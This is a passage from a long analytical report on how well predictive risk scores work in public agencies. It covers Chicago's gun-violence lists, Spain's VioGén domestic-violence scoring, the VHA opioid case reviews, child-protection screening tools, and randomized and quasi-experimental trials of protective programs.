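Whether 0.7 percent is a high risk depends on the comparison. It is 233 times the rate for Chicago residents without a criminal record, but only about twice the rate for the 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one arrest link to an earlier homicide victim. Police could have found that larger group without a formula, so the scoring added little.

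The formula could not have done much better, because it counted only those links, and only 67 of the 405 victims had any. If police had listed all of the roughly 18,000 people with a link, they would still have missed 338 victims, including 85 with no criminal record.

Accuracy also depends heavily on what counts as a correct forecast. Three people on the list (0.7 percent) died by homicide, but 29 (6.8 percent) were shot or arrested for a shooting within the year. The model's developers later reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people on a newer version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. That figure covers a broader outcome and a longer period than the 0.7 percent, though the newer model may well be better too. Arrests are also a poor test of a police list, because officers investigating a shooting may look first at the people on it.

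Heller and colleagues avoided that problem by predicting who would be shot, fatally or not, rather than who would be arrested. In the early 2010s, fewer than 10 percent of nonfatal shootings in Chicago led to an arrest, so arrest records reveal little about who fires guns. Victims are much easier to count because most seek medical care and Illinois requires health care providers to report gunshot injuries to the police.

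Heller and colleagues' model used 1,411 variables, including a person's own arrests and victimizations and those of people involved in the same incidents. They report in the July 2024 revision of their paper that 83 of the 500 people with the highest scores were shot within 18 months, which is 16.6 percent, or 106 times the citywide rate. They calculate that an intervention that halved these people's risk would be worth up to $190,900 per person.

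The 16.6 percent is about 24 times the 0.7 percent for version 1, mostly because the later test counted shooting victims instead of homicide victims. Chicago had 4,244 shooting victims during the 18-month test, over ten times the 405 homicide victims in the earlier one. Since the lists were of similar length, the share of all victims that each list included is a fairer comparison. That share rose from 0.7 percent to 2.0 percent, which is a real improvement, but the later list still missed 98 percent of the victims.

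On a longer list of the 4,244 people with the highest scores, 11.5 percent were shot, and those who were shot made up 11.5 percent of all victims. No threshold could have included every victim, because the model scored only people with at least one arrest or two reported victimizations in the previous 50 months, and a third of the victims had neither. More elaborate statistics would not solve this, and they helped only modestly among the people with scores. At the same list length, the machine learning model found about 10 percent more victims than an ordinary linear regression.

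Heller and colleagues found that Black people's scores were not inflated on average, although the main worry about police data is that heavy policing of Black neighborhoods will inflate them. Black people had higher predicted risks than other groups, but they were shot at about the rates the model forecast. The model was biased in whom it could score, covering 78 percent of the Black men who were later shot but half or fewer of the victims in other groups. Heavier policing would therefore give Black men a better chance of receiving help if a city used the scores to offer services, but would expose them to still more policing if the city used the scores to direct patrols.

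### VioGén and false reassurance

A low score can also hurt people, though debates about these models focus mostly on false positives. Spain's VioGén system, which the interior ministry introduced in 2007, scores the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. A police officer answers yes-or-no questions, 35 in one 2022 case, about things like weapons, jealousy and recent threats. The software then places the woman in one of five tiers, from negligible to extreme. Police may patrol near the homes of women in the higher tiers and track the aggressors, while women in the lower tiers get mainly follow-up calls.

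VioGén is used to ration protection among people who have already asked for it, so the most worrying error is a false negative, in which someone in danger is rated as low risk. A New York Times investigation, reprinted as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after the program had scored them. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56 percent) at negligible or low risk.

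The scores still had some value. About 83 percent of active cases in 2024 were classified as facing little risk. If that share was similar in earlier years, the 17 percent of women rated medium or higher accounted for 44 percent of the deaths and were nearly four times as likely to be killed as women rated lower. Most of the women killed had been rated lower because that group was much larger.

The ministry objects that some of these killings took place more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. It also says that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, since about 0.03 percent of the 814,000 women who reported violence were killed after an assessment. These points about homicide are reasonable, but further violence is not rare. According to the ministry's own figures, 8 percent of women rated negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated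 low risk reported being harmed again. A 14 percent risk is "low" only compared with the risk for other women who have reported violence, and anyone who sees the label without the number could easily think the woman is safe.

Some officials seem to have read it that way. The score was meant to help police set priorities, but in 2016 a judge near Seville cited Stefany González Escarraman's negligible score, along with her husband's lack of a criminal record, when refusing her a restraining order. Her husband killed her about a month later. Lobna Hemid, whom the system rated at low risk in 2022, got a restraining order, but her husband ignored it. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told that the police would do nothing because the score was low. Her husband killed her seven weeks after the assessment.

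Officers can overrule the software, but they accept its score about 95 percent of the time. An officer who thinks carefully may often agree with the score, so that figure alone does not prove blind deference. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggests having people state their own decision before they see the machine's. Comparing the two would show how often officers reach the same decision independently.

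A woman who is frightened, ashamed or dependent on her partner may leave out facts that would raise her score, and better judgment would not make up for the missing information. One woman from a southern village, identified only as Luz, repeatedly received low scores because she was afraid to tell officers everything, and she knew some of them personally. After a specialist lawyer helped her, the system rated her at extreme risk and she received round-the-clock protection.

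Outsiders have had trouble checking the system. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) reports criticism that researchers who work on the tool with the government also evaluate it. Eticas, a Spanish organization that audits algorithms, offered a free and confidential internal audit, but the ministry did not approve it in 2018, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Eticas instead used public data and interviews with survivors. Data on women who were killed can reveal false negatives, but calculating how often each tier is wrong requires the ministry's full records.

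The government announced a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and police must enter more information about her. Dropping the label removes the most misleading reassurance, but a woman moved from "no risk" to "low risk" is no safer unless she also gets more protection.

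The argument has since shifted to whether the system rates too few women as being in serious danger. *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of the algorithms because only 1 percent of active cases were rated high or extreme. That small share is not necessarily an error, and checking it would require the ministry to publish how often women in the lower tiers are attacked.

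It would also need the staff to protect more women. Bolaños (2026), in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, quotes a senior prosecutor who considers VioGén 2 a good tool, but the specialist units that assess victims are overloaded or do not yet exist. Formal protection does not always work either. Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, reports that the system had almost 107,000 active cases in November 2026 and that eight victims had restraining orders when they died. The interior ministry is preparing another protocol, with new risk factors drawn from dozens of killings and attempted killings. According to Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, the next government will have to introduce it.

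### Harms that the tests miss or cannot see

All these tests depend on someone recording the harm. Reports from VHA's own facilities identify only about one in three suicides among its patients, according to McCarthy, so VHA also uses national death certificate data. A hospital that relied on its own incident reports would count most patients who died by suicide as safe, and would count correct flags on them as false positives.

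Repeat domestic violence is harder to count because the figures include only women who report it. A woman who went to the police once, received a low score and got little protection may decide not to go back, which would make the low tiers look safer than they are. Women who never report have no score to test. Of the 990 women killed by a current or former partner in Spain since 2007, 743 had never entered the system. Tests of child protection models have the same problem.

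Protection also changes the results. If guarding women at extreme risk prevents attacks, VioGén will look less accurate than it is. In Chicago, a person may have a low predicted risk partly because similar people were in prison or already receiving help during the years used to fit the model. Heller and colleagues state that they predict risk under existing levels of intervention, incarceration and mortality.

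They argue that such forecasts are still necessary for finding out who would benefit from a new program. If hardly anyone in a study would be shot without the program, even an excellent program can prevent almost no shootings, and researchers will struggle to detect its effect. To detect a halving of risk, researchers would need 61 percent more participants if they recruited from the second-highest percentile of predicted risk instead of the highest.

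## Randomized trials of risk scores and protective programs

### What random assignment adds

To find out whether acting on a forecast helps, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same people if nobody had acted. Comparing flagged people who received help with flagged people who did not is unreliable, because the two groups usually differed beforehand. Clinicians may try hardest to reach the patients who worry them most, and the patients who answer the phone may be the ones who are coping best. In a randomized trial, researchers assign help at random, so any earlier differences between the groups are due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large those differences are likely to be.

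Researchers normally compare everyone who was randomly offered help, including those who declined it, with everyone who was not. This measures the effect of the offer, which is usually smaller than the effect of the help on those who accept it. Excluding people who declined would reintroduce selection bias, because those who accept may be more motivated or more desperate than those who refuse.

A program's effect on a rare harm is hard to detect, as Heller and colleagues noted of shootings. If 1 percent of people come to harm in a year and a program halves that rate, researchers with 1,000 people in each group should expect 10 cases without the program and 5 with it, a gap that chance could easily produce. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data, therefore matters as much as the best estimate. When the effect is expressed as a ratio between the two groups, an interval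 that includes 1 means the program may have made no difference.

### Risk scores for people who already had to decide

The most informative trial of a tool like Allegheny's took place in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2025) reports the trial, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and randomly assigned households to a treatment group, whose risk scores the teams could see, or a control group, whose scores they could not. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. Like Allegheny's, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted a child's removal from home. The county set no default or threshold, and the teams could ignore the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where they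 could see it.

The trial covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers had not had. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that are more common among maltreated children, such as injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into one index. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4.6 percent of the time). Children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest, a difference about nine times as large. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21 percent (*p* = 0.068). The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell by about 9 per 1,000 (*p* = 0.004), although Grimon and Mills had not registered that comparison in advance.

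These results are encouraging but fragile. The main one is barely significant at the 5 percent level, and Grimon and Mills chose how to combine the hospital measures after registering them separately. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their study plans, lists many other possible outcomes, from repeat reports to vaccinations and truancy. An earlier version of the paper, with 3,431 children and five kinds of hospital visit, put the fall in injury admissions at 29 percent. The trial is also part of a research program led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, and Vaithianathan's group built the tool, though the group had no control over what hospitals recorded.

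Surprisingly, the score seems to have helped teams choose better which children to investigate without making them more likely to investigate those with high scores. Teams investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without it. When they had the score, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards, by 0.06 standard deviations, although that estimate is only marginally significant. Investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when teams had it, compared with 6 percent when teams did not.

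Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as the roughly half of cases in which the team's notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear", many of which were presumably marginal. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and left them freer to think about the new allegation, which the model did not use. When teams had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes. But Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding workers to consider the family's past.

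This explanation is consistent with the difference between being at high risk and benefiting from an investigation. Thirty percent of the children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year, so another one might have added little. Workers could take that into account. Grimon and Mills estimate from simulations that a rule of investigating every child with a high score, regardless of such history, would have done worse than the teams did with the score. They could not test this directly because the law did not allow an algorithm to make the decisions alone.

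The trial also offers limited evidence on race. When teams did not have the score, they investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores. This gap largely disappeared when teams had the score, although critics had feared the score would widen it. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in the comparison may have had as few as 23 children. Across all Black children, the investigation rate fell by about 13 percentage points, with wide uncertainty. Gaps in hospital-recorded harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but none of those changes was statistically significant.

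*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, in which a score seems to have worked differently. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Supervisors who received a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, with little change for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial gaps widened.

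In Northampton, unlike in Colorado, the score led to more intervention for the highest-scoring children. The fall in later reports may reflect less maltreatment, but it is weaker evidence than hospital records because a child who moves to a foster home also moves away from the relatives, neighbors and teachers who might have made the next report. Foster care also seriously harms a family if the score was wrong.

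### Mandatory case reviews for veterans on opioids

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) tested the effect of requiring clinicians to review the care of patients with high risk scores. Its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) estimates the risk of an overdose or a suicide-related event for every patient with an opioid prescription. In March 2018, VHA required its medical centers to have a multidisciplinary team of clinicians review the care of patients in the top 1 percent of risk. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* describes how each center was randomly assigned to extend these mandatory reviews to the top 5 percent after either 9 or 15 months.

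In this stepped-wedge design, every site eventually adopts the policy, and only the date is random. The design suits an agency that does not want to withhold a safety measure indefinitely. The lower threshold added patients between the top 1 percent and the top 5 percent of risk. While only some centers had expanded their reviews, researchers could compare patients in this group who were covered by the mandate with patients at similar risk who were not.

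Strombotne, Legler and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*, followed 44,042 patients on opioids at all 140 VHA medical centers. Patients under a mandate for reviews had about five times the odds of receiving one, and clinicians took about one extra precaution for every two of these patients. Their odds of dying from any cause within four months were 22 percent lower (odds ratio 0.78, 95 percent interval 0.65 to 0.94). But the researchers detected no effect on overdoses, suicide attempts and the other serious events the reviews were meant to prevent.

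That combination is hard to interpret. Patients with high opioid scores often have several illnesses, and a team that reviews a record because of overdose risk may notice a neglected heart condition or a dangerous mix of drugs. Closer attention could also lead staff to record more overdoses and suicide attempts, which would hide a real fall in these events. Chance could explain part of the drop in deaths, although the interval excludes zero effect by a fair margin. An agency that cared only about overdoses would have judged the program a failure, but the trial gives good reason to continue the reviews. It is much weaker evidence that they work by preventing the events the score predicts.

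### Offers of help to people at high risk

In the Colorado and VHA trials, random assignment changed how professionals handled their existing cases. Other trials have offered something new to the people at risk. Among the most generous of these programs was READI Chicago (Rapid Employment and Development Initiative), which offered men at high risk of gun violence an 18-month job, cognitive behavioral therapy, which trains people to notice and change habits of thought, and other support. An algorithm identified some of the men, and people, including outreach workers who knew them, referred others.

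*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Kapustin and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which 2,456 men were randomly assigned to be offered the program or not. The program had identified people in real danger, since the control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimizations per 100 men over 20 months. Of the men offered the program, 55 percent started it, about the same share as in programs for people at much lower risk.

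The main outcome the researchers had chosen was an index of three measures of serious violence: being the victim of a shooting or homicide, arrest for a shooting or homicide, and arrest for other serious violent crime. After 20 months there was no statistically significant change in the index, so the trial did not establish on that outcome that READI reduces violence.

One of the three components looked much better, with arrests for shootings and homicides falling by 65 percent. After the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes, however, the *p* value was 0.13, so the drop could plausibly be due to chance. The figure also rests on few events, because so few shootings in Chicago lead to an arrest. The estimated savings to society were statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), because a single shooting is so costly that it counts for far more in that calculation than in the index. NBER's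 *Combating Gun Violence with Job Opportunities and Therapy* puts the benefits at 3.8 times the program's cost on a narrow count and 18.8 times on a broader one. A city with money to spend could reasonably fund the program, though the benefits remain uncertain.

The clearest effects were among men referred by outreach workers, a subgroup the researchers had specified in advance. In that group, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 percent and victimizations by 43 percent, and both results remained significant after adjustment for multiple tests. The declines were concentrated among the referred men whom the algorithm also rated as high risk. A plausible explanation is that the algorithm found men who were in danger, and the outreach workers could tell which of them were ready to take a job and change how they lived. That would match Colorado, where the score helped people who had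 information the model lacked. But the trial's main result was null, so a second trial is needed to confirm the subgroup result.

Offers of help can also go wrong. Four US health systems tested two inexpensive programs for outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine depression questionnaire. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the trial's protocol, describes both. In one, called care management, staff contacted patients to assess their risk and helped them get follow-up care. The other used interactive online lessons to teach skills from dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment for people who have trouble managing intense emotions, and a coach sent reminders and encouragement. Staff delivered most of this by secure messages through the patient's online medical account. Both programs were added to usual care, and patients could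 ignore either.

*Effect of offering care management or online dialectical behavior therapy skills training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) reports on the 18,882 patients who entered the trial between 2015 and 2018. The health systems assigned patients to groups automatically, before contacting anyone, and approached only those in the two program groups. The trial therefore included people who would never have volunteered for research, as a real outreach program would. The main outcome was fatal or nonfatal self-harm in the 18 months after patients entered the trial.

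| Group | Self-harm within 18 months | Rate compared with usual care (97.5% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 3.10% | |
| Care management | 3.27% | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Online skills training | 3.92% | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

Care management made no clear difference. The confidence interval ran from a 16 percent reduction in self-harm to a 37 percent increase, which makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. Among people offered skills training, about one more person in every 120 self-harmed than under usual care, a narrowly statistically significant increase. The estimate for severe self-harm was similar, at 1.34 times the usual-care rate, but its interval ran from 0.94 to 1.91.

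Nobody knows why the training would have hurt people. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *UH3 Project* reports that patients who started one of the programs and stopped within three months had the highest risk of self-harm. Perhaps people who tried the lessons and gave up felt that they had failed, or that nothing would help. But patients who were getting worse may have been more likely to drop out. Dropping out was not randomized, so the trial cannot separate these two explanations. Patients in touch with a coach might also have been more willing to tell a doctor about self-harm, which would raise the recorded rate without raising the true one.

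Psychiatric News (2022) quotes Simon and his colleagues as saying that the findings "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk". That is right, since the trial tested only two low-intensity programs, delivered mostly online, and a conversation with a clinician the patient knows could work better. But the result weakens the case for low-cost outreach to large numbers of people. Ross and colleagues' low accuracy requirement for safety planning with calls holds only if the contact reduces risk. If contact raises risk, a model that finds more people at risk will lead to more harm.

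### Harms that took decades to find

The oldest trial of help for people thought likely to get into trouble began in Massachusetts in the 1930s. Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and Harvard professor, wanted to know whether a steady friendship with an adult could keep boys out of crime. His committee recruited boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class areas of Cambridge and Somerville, most of them referred by their schools. Many had shown what the committee considered warning signs, such as truancy, petty theft or, in the youngest, temper tantrums. The committee also enrolled a similar number of boys it considered average, so that taking part would not label anyone as a future criminal.

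*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a trial that started its program in 1939. Psychologists matched the boys in pairs on 142 characteristics and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counselor. Paid counselors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their families. Boys in the control group got no special help. Wartime shortages cut the trial from 650 boys to 506 in 1942, but when the staff dropped one boy they also dropped his match.

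Assessments in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. In the late 1970s, 30 years after the program ended, the criminologist Joan McCord traced the men, who were then about 47. Those who had been given a counselor were significantly more likely to have committed two or more crimes, to show symptoms of alcoholism or signs of mental illness, and to have high blood pressure or heart trouble. They held less prestigious jobs, and more of them had died before 35. McCord's findings alarmed social workers, who were then adopting individual counseling for troubled children.

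It is still uncertain why the treated boys did worse. McCord later co-wrote a paper on how interventions can do harm by bringing troubled young people together, and the program's summer camps may have had that effect. The boys may also have come to rely on support that ended abruptly in 1945, when the program ran out of resources. Chance may have contributed too, since the coin tosses left the treated boys slightly worse off at the start. Among them, 31 percent had an absent father, compared with 23 percent of the control group.

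Welsh and colleagues followed the men until the end of 2017, 72 years after the program ended, by which time 88 percent had died. In the 235 pairs in which they could trace both men, 220 of the treated men and 210 of the others had died, a ratio of 1.05 (95 percent interval 0.99 to 1.11). Deaths before age 40 were also similar, with a ratio of 1.15 (95 percent interval 0.55 to 2.43). They conclude that the harmful effect on mortality seen in middle age did not persist.

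Their data do not rule out harm, however. When nearly everyone in a trial has died, the share of deaths in each group will be almost equal whatever the program did. The timing of deaths is a better measure. At any given age, the treated men were dying at an estimated 1.18 times the rate of the others (interval 0.98 to 1.41), which is compatible with both no effect and substantial harm. Welsh and colleagues did not re-examine crime, drinking or mental illness, so McCord's findings are still the latest evidence on those outcomes. Overall, the program seems not to have helped the boys and probably harmed some of them, but its effect on how long they lived is unclear.

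A trial in Milwaukee raised similar worries about a much harsher intervention. In the 1980s more than half of US states passed laws that required police to arrest suspects in minor domestic assaults, partly because an experiment in Minnesota had found that arrest reduced repeat violence over six months. Police in Milwaukee then took part in a larger test in 1987 and 1988. Officers who had grounds to arrest someone for a minor domestic assault telephoned researchers, who opened a sealed envelope with a random instruction to arrest the suspect or to give a warning and leave. The victim had no say in the decision, and officers followed the instruction in 98 percent of cases. Most arrested suspects went home within half a day, and prosecutors charged very few of them.

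Sherman's *Policing Domestic Violence 1967–2017* concludes from this and related experiments that arrest reduces repeat violence in the short run among suspects with jobs but increases it among those without. In *Increased Homicide Victimization of Suspects Arrested for Domestic Assault*, Sherman and Harris (2013) followed the suspects for 23 years and found that the ones police had arrested were more likely to become homicide victims.

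The same two researchers then searched death records for the 1,125 victims. According to Time magazine, 91 had died, 70 of them after their partner's arrest and 21 after a warning. Police had arrested two-thirds of the suspects, so the death rate was 9.3 percent among victims in the arrest group and 5.7 percent in the warning group. The risk of death was 64 percent higher after an arrest (95 percent interval: 2 to 163 percent).

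Only three of the 91 deaths were murders, and murder was equally rare in both groups, so violent partners do not explain the difference. Most of the deaths were from heart disease and other illnesses. The researchers suggest that seeing a partner in handcuffs, and living with the lost income or shame afterward, caused lasting stress that damaged the victims' health. They had no interviews with victims after the first six months, so this explanation is a guess. Longer custody was followed by more deaths than shorter custody, which fits the idea that arrest itself did the damage, but the difference was modest.

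There are good reasons to be cautious about the result. Nobody had predicted it, and the lower end of the interval is close to no effect. The groups also differed at the start in their partners' employment and in both partners' arrest records, though adjusting for these differences made the estimated effect larger.

The increase in deaths was 98 percent among Black victims and 9 percent among white victims, but these figures don't establish that arrest endangers only Black women, as many readers have concluded. The study included only 334 white victims, and the confidence interval for them runs from half the risk of death to more than double. The study also compared many subgroups, so some large differences would be expected by chance. The best check would be to follow up the victims from similar experiments conducted in other cities in the same period. Until then, the Milwaukee results are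 a serious reason to doubt that arresting a partner for a minor assault protects the victim, but they don't prove that arrest causes deaths.

### Voluntary, sustained and skilled help

In the trials, the programs that helped were not consistently the ones that people chose freely, that lasted, and that skilled staff delivered.

| Program | Could the person refuse? | How long it lasted | Who acted | Main result |
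|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado risk score | Not the score, and an investigation only at some risk | One decision per report | Social workers | Slightly less hospital-recorded harm |
| Northampton risk score | Not the score, and a court can order foster care | One decision per referral | Child protection supervisors | Fewer later reports |
| STORM case review | No | A review of the patient's care | Team of clinicians | Fewer deaths, no detectable change in overdoses or suicide attempts |
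| READI Chicago | Yes | 18 months | Employers, therapists, support staff | No significant change in violence index |
| Care management | Yes | Occasional contact | Care managers, mostly online | No significant change in self-harm |
| Online skills training | Yes | Online lessons with reminders | Program with a coach | More self-harm |
| Cambridge-Somerville | Largely | 5.5 years on average | Paid counselors | Worse lives at 30 years |
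| Milwaukee arrests | No | Hours | Police | More deaths among victims |

An agency cannot assume that an offer is harmless just because people can decline it. Patients could delete the messages about skills training, yet offering the training still seems to have raised their risk. Veterans had no say in the STORM reviews, and fewer of them died. Letting people refuse is still valuable, because it limits how much an unwanted intervention can do to them and respects those who know their own situation better than a model does.

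Program length doesn't explain the results any better. The Cambridge-Somerville counselors worked with the boys far longer than the other programs worked with their participants, and those boys had some of the worst results. A long relationship gives a program more time to do harm as well as good. READI lasted 18 months, was voluntary and employed trained staff, but its main result was null.

Skill has the most support. Professionals with detailed knowledge of each case made the decisions in Colorado, Northampton and the STORM reviews, whereas skills training relied mostly on automated lessons and the Milwaukee police had no protective service to offer beyond a few hours of custody. But the Cambridge-Somerville counselors were also professionals, and they had warmth, time and good reputations, though no tested method for preventing crime. Their program is a strong counterexample to the idea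 that employing paid professionals is enough, but skill in the sense of using a method that has worked in earlier trials may well matter a great deal.

Another difference between the programs fits the results at least as well. The three with the most favorable results all helped professionals make decisions that were already part of their job, and the Colorado program did so without increasing the number of families investigated. The other programs brought a new person or event into someone's life. This pattern is consistent with the argument that forecasts are easier to defend where somebody has to decide anyway. But such patterns are easy to find after seeing the results, and seven trials with different populations, outcomes and eras are too few to test this one against the alternatives. The sample is also skewed, because Cambridge-Somerville and Milwaukee are famous partly for having turned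 out badly.

Differences in the length of follow-up may distort the comparison most. Researchers found the harms in Cambridge-Somerville and Milwaukee after decades, while the favorable results were measured within months or at most a few years. If McCord had stopped with the 1956 assessment, Cambridge-Somerville would look ineffective but harmless. The newer trials may never get a comparable long-term test, because Colorado's workers could use the score for every family once the trial ended, and every VHA center eventually had to expand its reviews. None of these researchers randomly assigned flagged people to a police visit at home or involuntary hospitalization, so the evidence on those interventions has to come from weaker comparisons.

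## Comparison studies of tools in use and of forced interventions

Agencies usually start using a risk score for everyone at once, and few would let researchers choose at random whom to confine in a psychiatric ward. So researchers have to look for people whom an agency treated differently for reasons largely unrelated to how they would have fared anyway.

### Comparisons without random assignment

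A *difference-in-differences* study compares the change in a place that adopts a tool with the change over the same period in a similar place that doesn't. Suppose the rate of some harm falls from 10 to 7 percent in a county that adopts a tool, and from 9 to 8 percent in a similar county without it. Researchers would attribute 2 of the 3 points to the tool, because the rate would probably have fallen by 1 point anyway. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool both counties' rates would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the rates moved together before the tool was adopted, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

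*Matching* compares each person who received an intervention with similar people who did not. It works only if the researchers have data on everything that both influenced the decision to intervene and predicts the outcome, but the data rarely include things like a police officer's hunch about someone.

A third method uses disagreement among decision-makers. Suppose two emergency doctors each see 1,000 randomly assigned patients. The first admits 600, and 20 of the 1,000 die. The second admits 900, and 23 die. If the two groups of patients were alike, the 300 extra admissions caused the 3 extra deaths, so admission raised the risk of death by 1 percentage point for the patients on whom the doctors disagreed. This estimate assumes that the doctors affect patients only through the decision to admit, and that the second doctor would admit everyone the first would. It applies only to the 300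 marginal cases, not to the 600 patients whom both doctors would admit.

A score cutoff allows a similar comparison. People just above and just below it are nearly alike, so if outcomes jump at the cutoff, the label is probably the cause, provided nothing else changes at that score.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Rittenhouse and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to study 79,725 neglect reports that Allegheny County received between January 2010 and September 2019. The county ran the tool on both Black and white families, so comparing them can show only whether the tool affected the two groups differently.

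Before the county began using the tool, its investigation rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for reports involving Black children than for reports involving white children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Part of the original gap reflected differences in the reports. Among reports with similar allegations and the same risk score, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and 3.1 points smaller afterwards. The researchers calculated the risk scores for the earlier years retroactively.

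The gap shrank most among reports with the highest scores, where the default is to investigate, falling by 6 points, or about two-thirds. The overall gap dropped sharply in the year the tool was introduced and then partly returned, but the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted. This suggests that the default reduced the gap more than the displayed score did. In the Colorado trial, where the county set no default, the gap closed mainly among children with low scores.

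For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues had a better comparison group in reports of abuse, which the county must investigate whatever the score. The county had deleted its abuse records from before 2015, which shortens the comparison. The simplest version of their calculation implies these changes in the share of reports followed by a removal within three months:

| Type of report | Black children | White children | Change in the gap |
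|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect, where staff used the score | −1.4 points | +0.5 points | −1.9 points |
| Abuse, where they did not | +0.3 points | +0.5 points | −0.2 points |

With adjustments for the type of report and the year, the tool appears to have cut the gap in removals by 1.7 points, or 48 percent. But this estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the data are compatible with anything from no change to almost closing the gap.

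The parallel-trends assumption is also open to question. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, as far as they know, no other change in screening coincided with the tool. But *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), an independent evaluation for the county, lists several. Most importantly, the county lowered the age limit for mandatory home visits from seven to four. This change makes the effect of the score harder to isolate, though it probably did not narrow the gap, since Black children seem to have fared better when staff had to visit.

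Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about 34,000 children reported after the tool was in full use with about 31,000 reported before. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days. Accuracy rose by this measure, but the gain partly faded, and faded faster for Black children. Decisions to dismiss a report may have become slightly less accurate, mostly for children aged four to six, who had just lost the guaranteed visit.

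The two studies seem to conflict on race. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the county had been investigating a shrinking share of reported children, that this decline stopped when the tool arrived, and that the change was larger for Black children. They projected each group's recent trend forward and measured departures from it, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues assumed that the gap between the groups would have stayed constant. The second assumption has somewhat better support because the gap showed no consistent trend over six years of earlier data. But a reader who trusted the shorter trend would view the tool less favorably.

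The two studies also differ on consistency. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less among 29 call screeners once the tool was in use. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that 11 screeners did not become significantly more or less consistent in their accuracy or in the share of reports they investigated, though the study probably had too little data to detect differences by race.

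It is harder to tell whether children were better off. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a dismissed report as a missed case if the county removed a child from that family within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of neglect reports involving white children, and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of those involving Black children. Needless investigations (those with no removal in the next six months) fell by about 4 percent in both groups. But they became more common among the highest-scoring reports, as expected under a rule that defaults to investigation.

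Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude from these figures that the tool probably made both groups better off. But removal is both the event the tool predicts and the county's own action, so a wrongful removal would count as a correct decision to investigate. And after the county dismisses a report, it usually can't remove a child unless the family comes to its attention again, so the count of missed cases depends partly on which families are reported twice.

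The researchers also tried counting an investigation as needless if it substantiated no allegation. By that measure, needless investigations fell by 18 percent in both groups. But among abuse investigations, which were chosen without the tool, the share that substantiated an allegation fell from roughly 22 percent to 12 percent over the same years. Rittenhouse and colleagues find this reassuring, because the general trend ran opposite to the drop in needless investigations. The falling share also suggests that the county's standard for substantiating an allegation may have been shifting, which would make substantiation a poor measure of whether an investigation was needed.

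The two researchers who built the tool still work with the county and have interests in a data analytics consulting company. They disclose this and report some unwelcome results, including the rebound in the overall gap. An evaluation by people with no stake in the tool, using hospital records as in Colorado, would be more convincing.

Cheng and co-authors (2022) compared the screeners' decisions with those the score would have produced if nobody had exercised judgment. The comparison can show what the screeners contribute, though Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss it as purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to run alone. Even if the score alone would have widened the racial gap, screeners who used it selectively could still have narrowed the gap that existed before. There is some evidence that they were selective. De-Arteaga and co-authors found that when a technical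 fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores, screeners were less likely to follow those than the correct ones.

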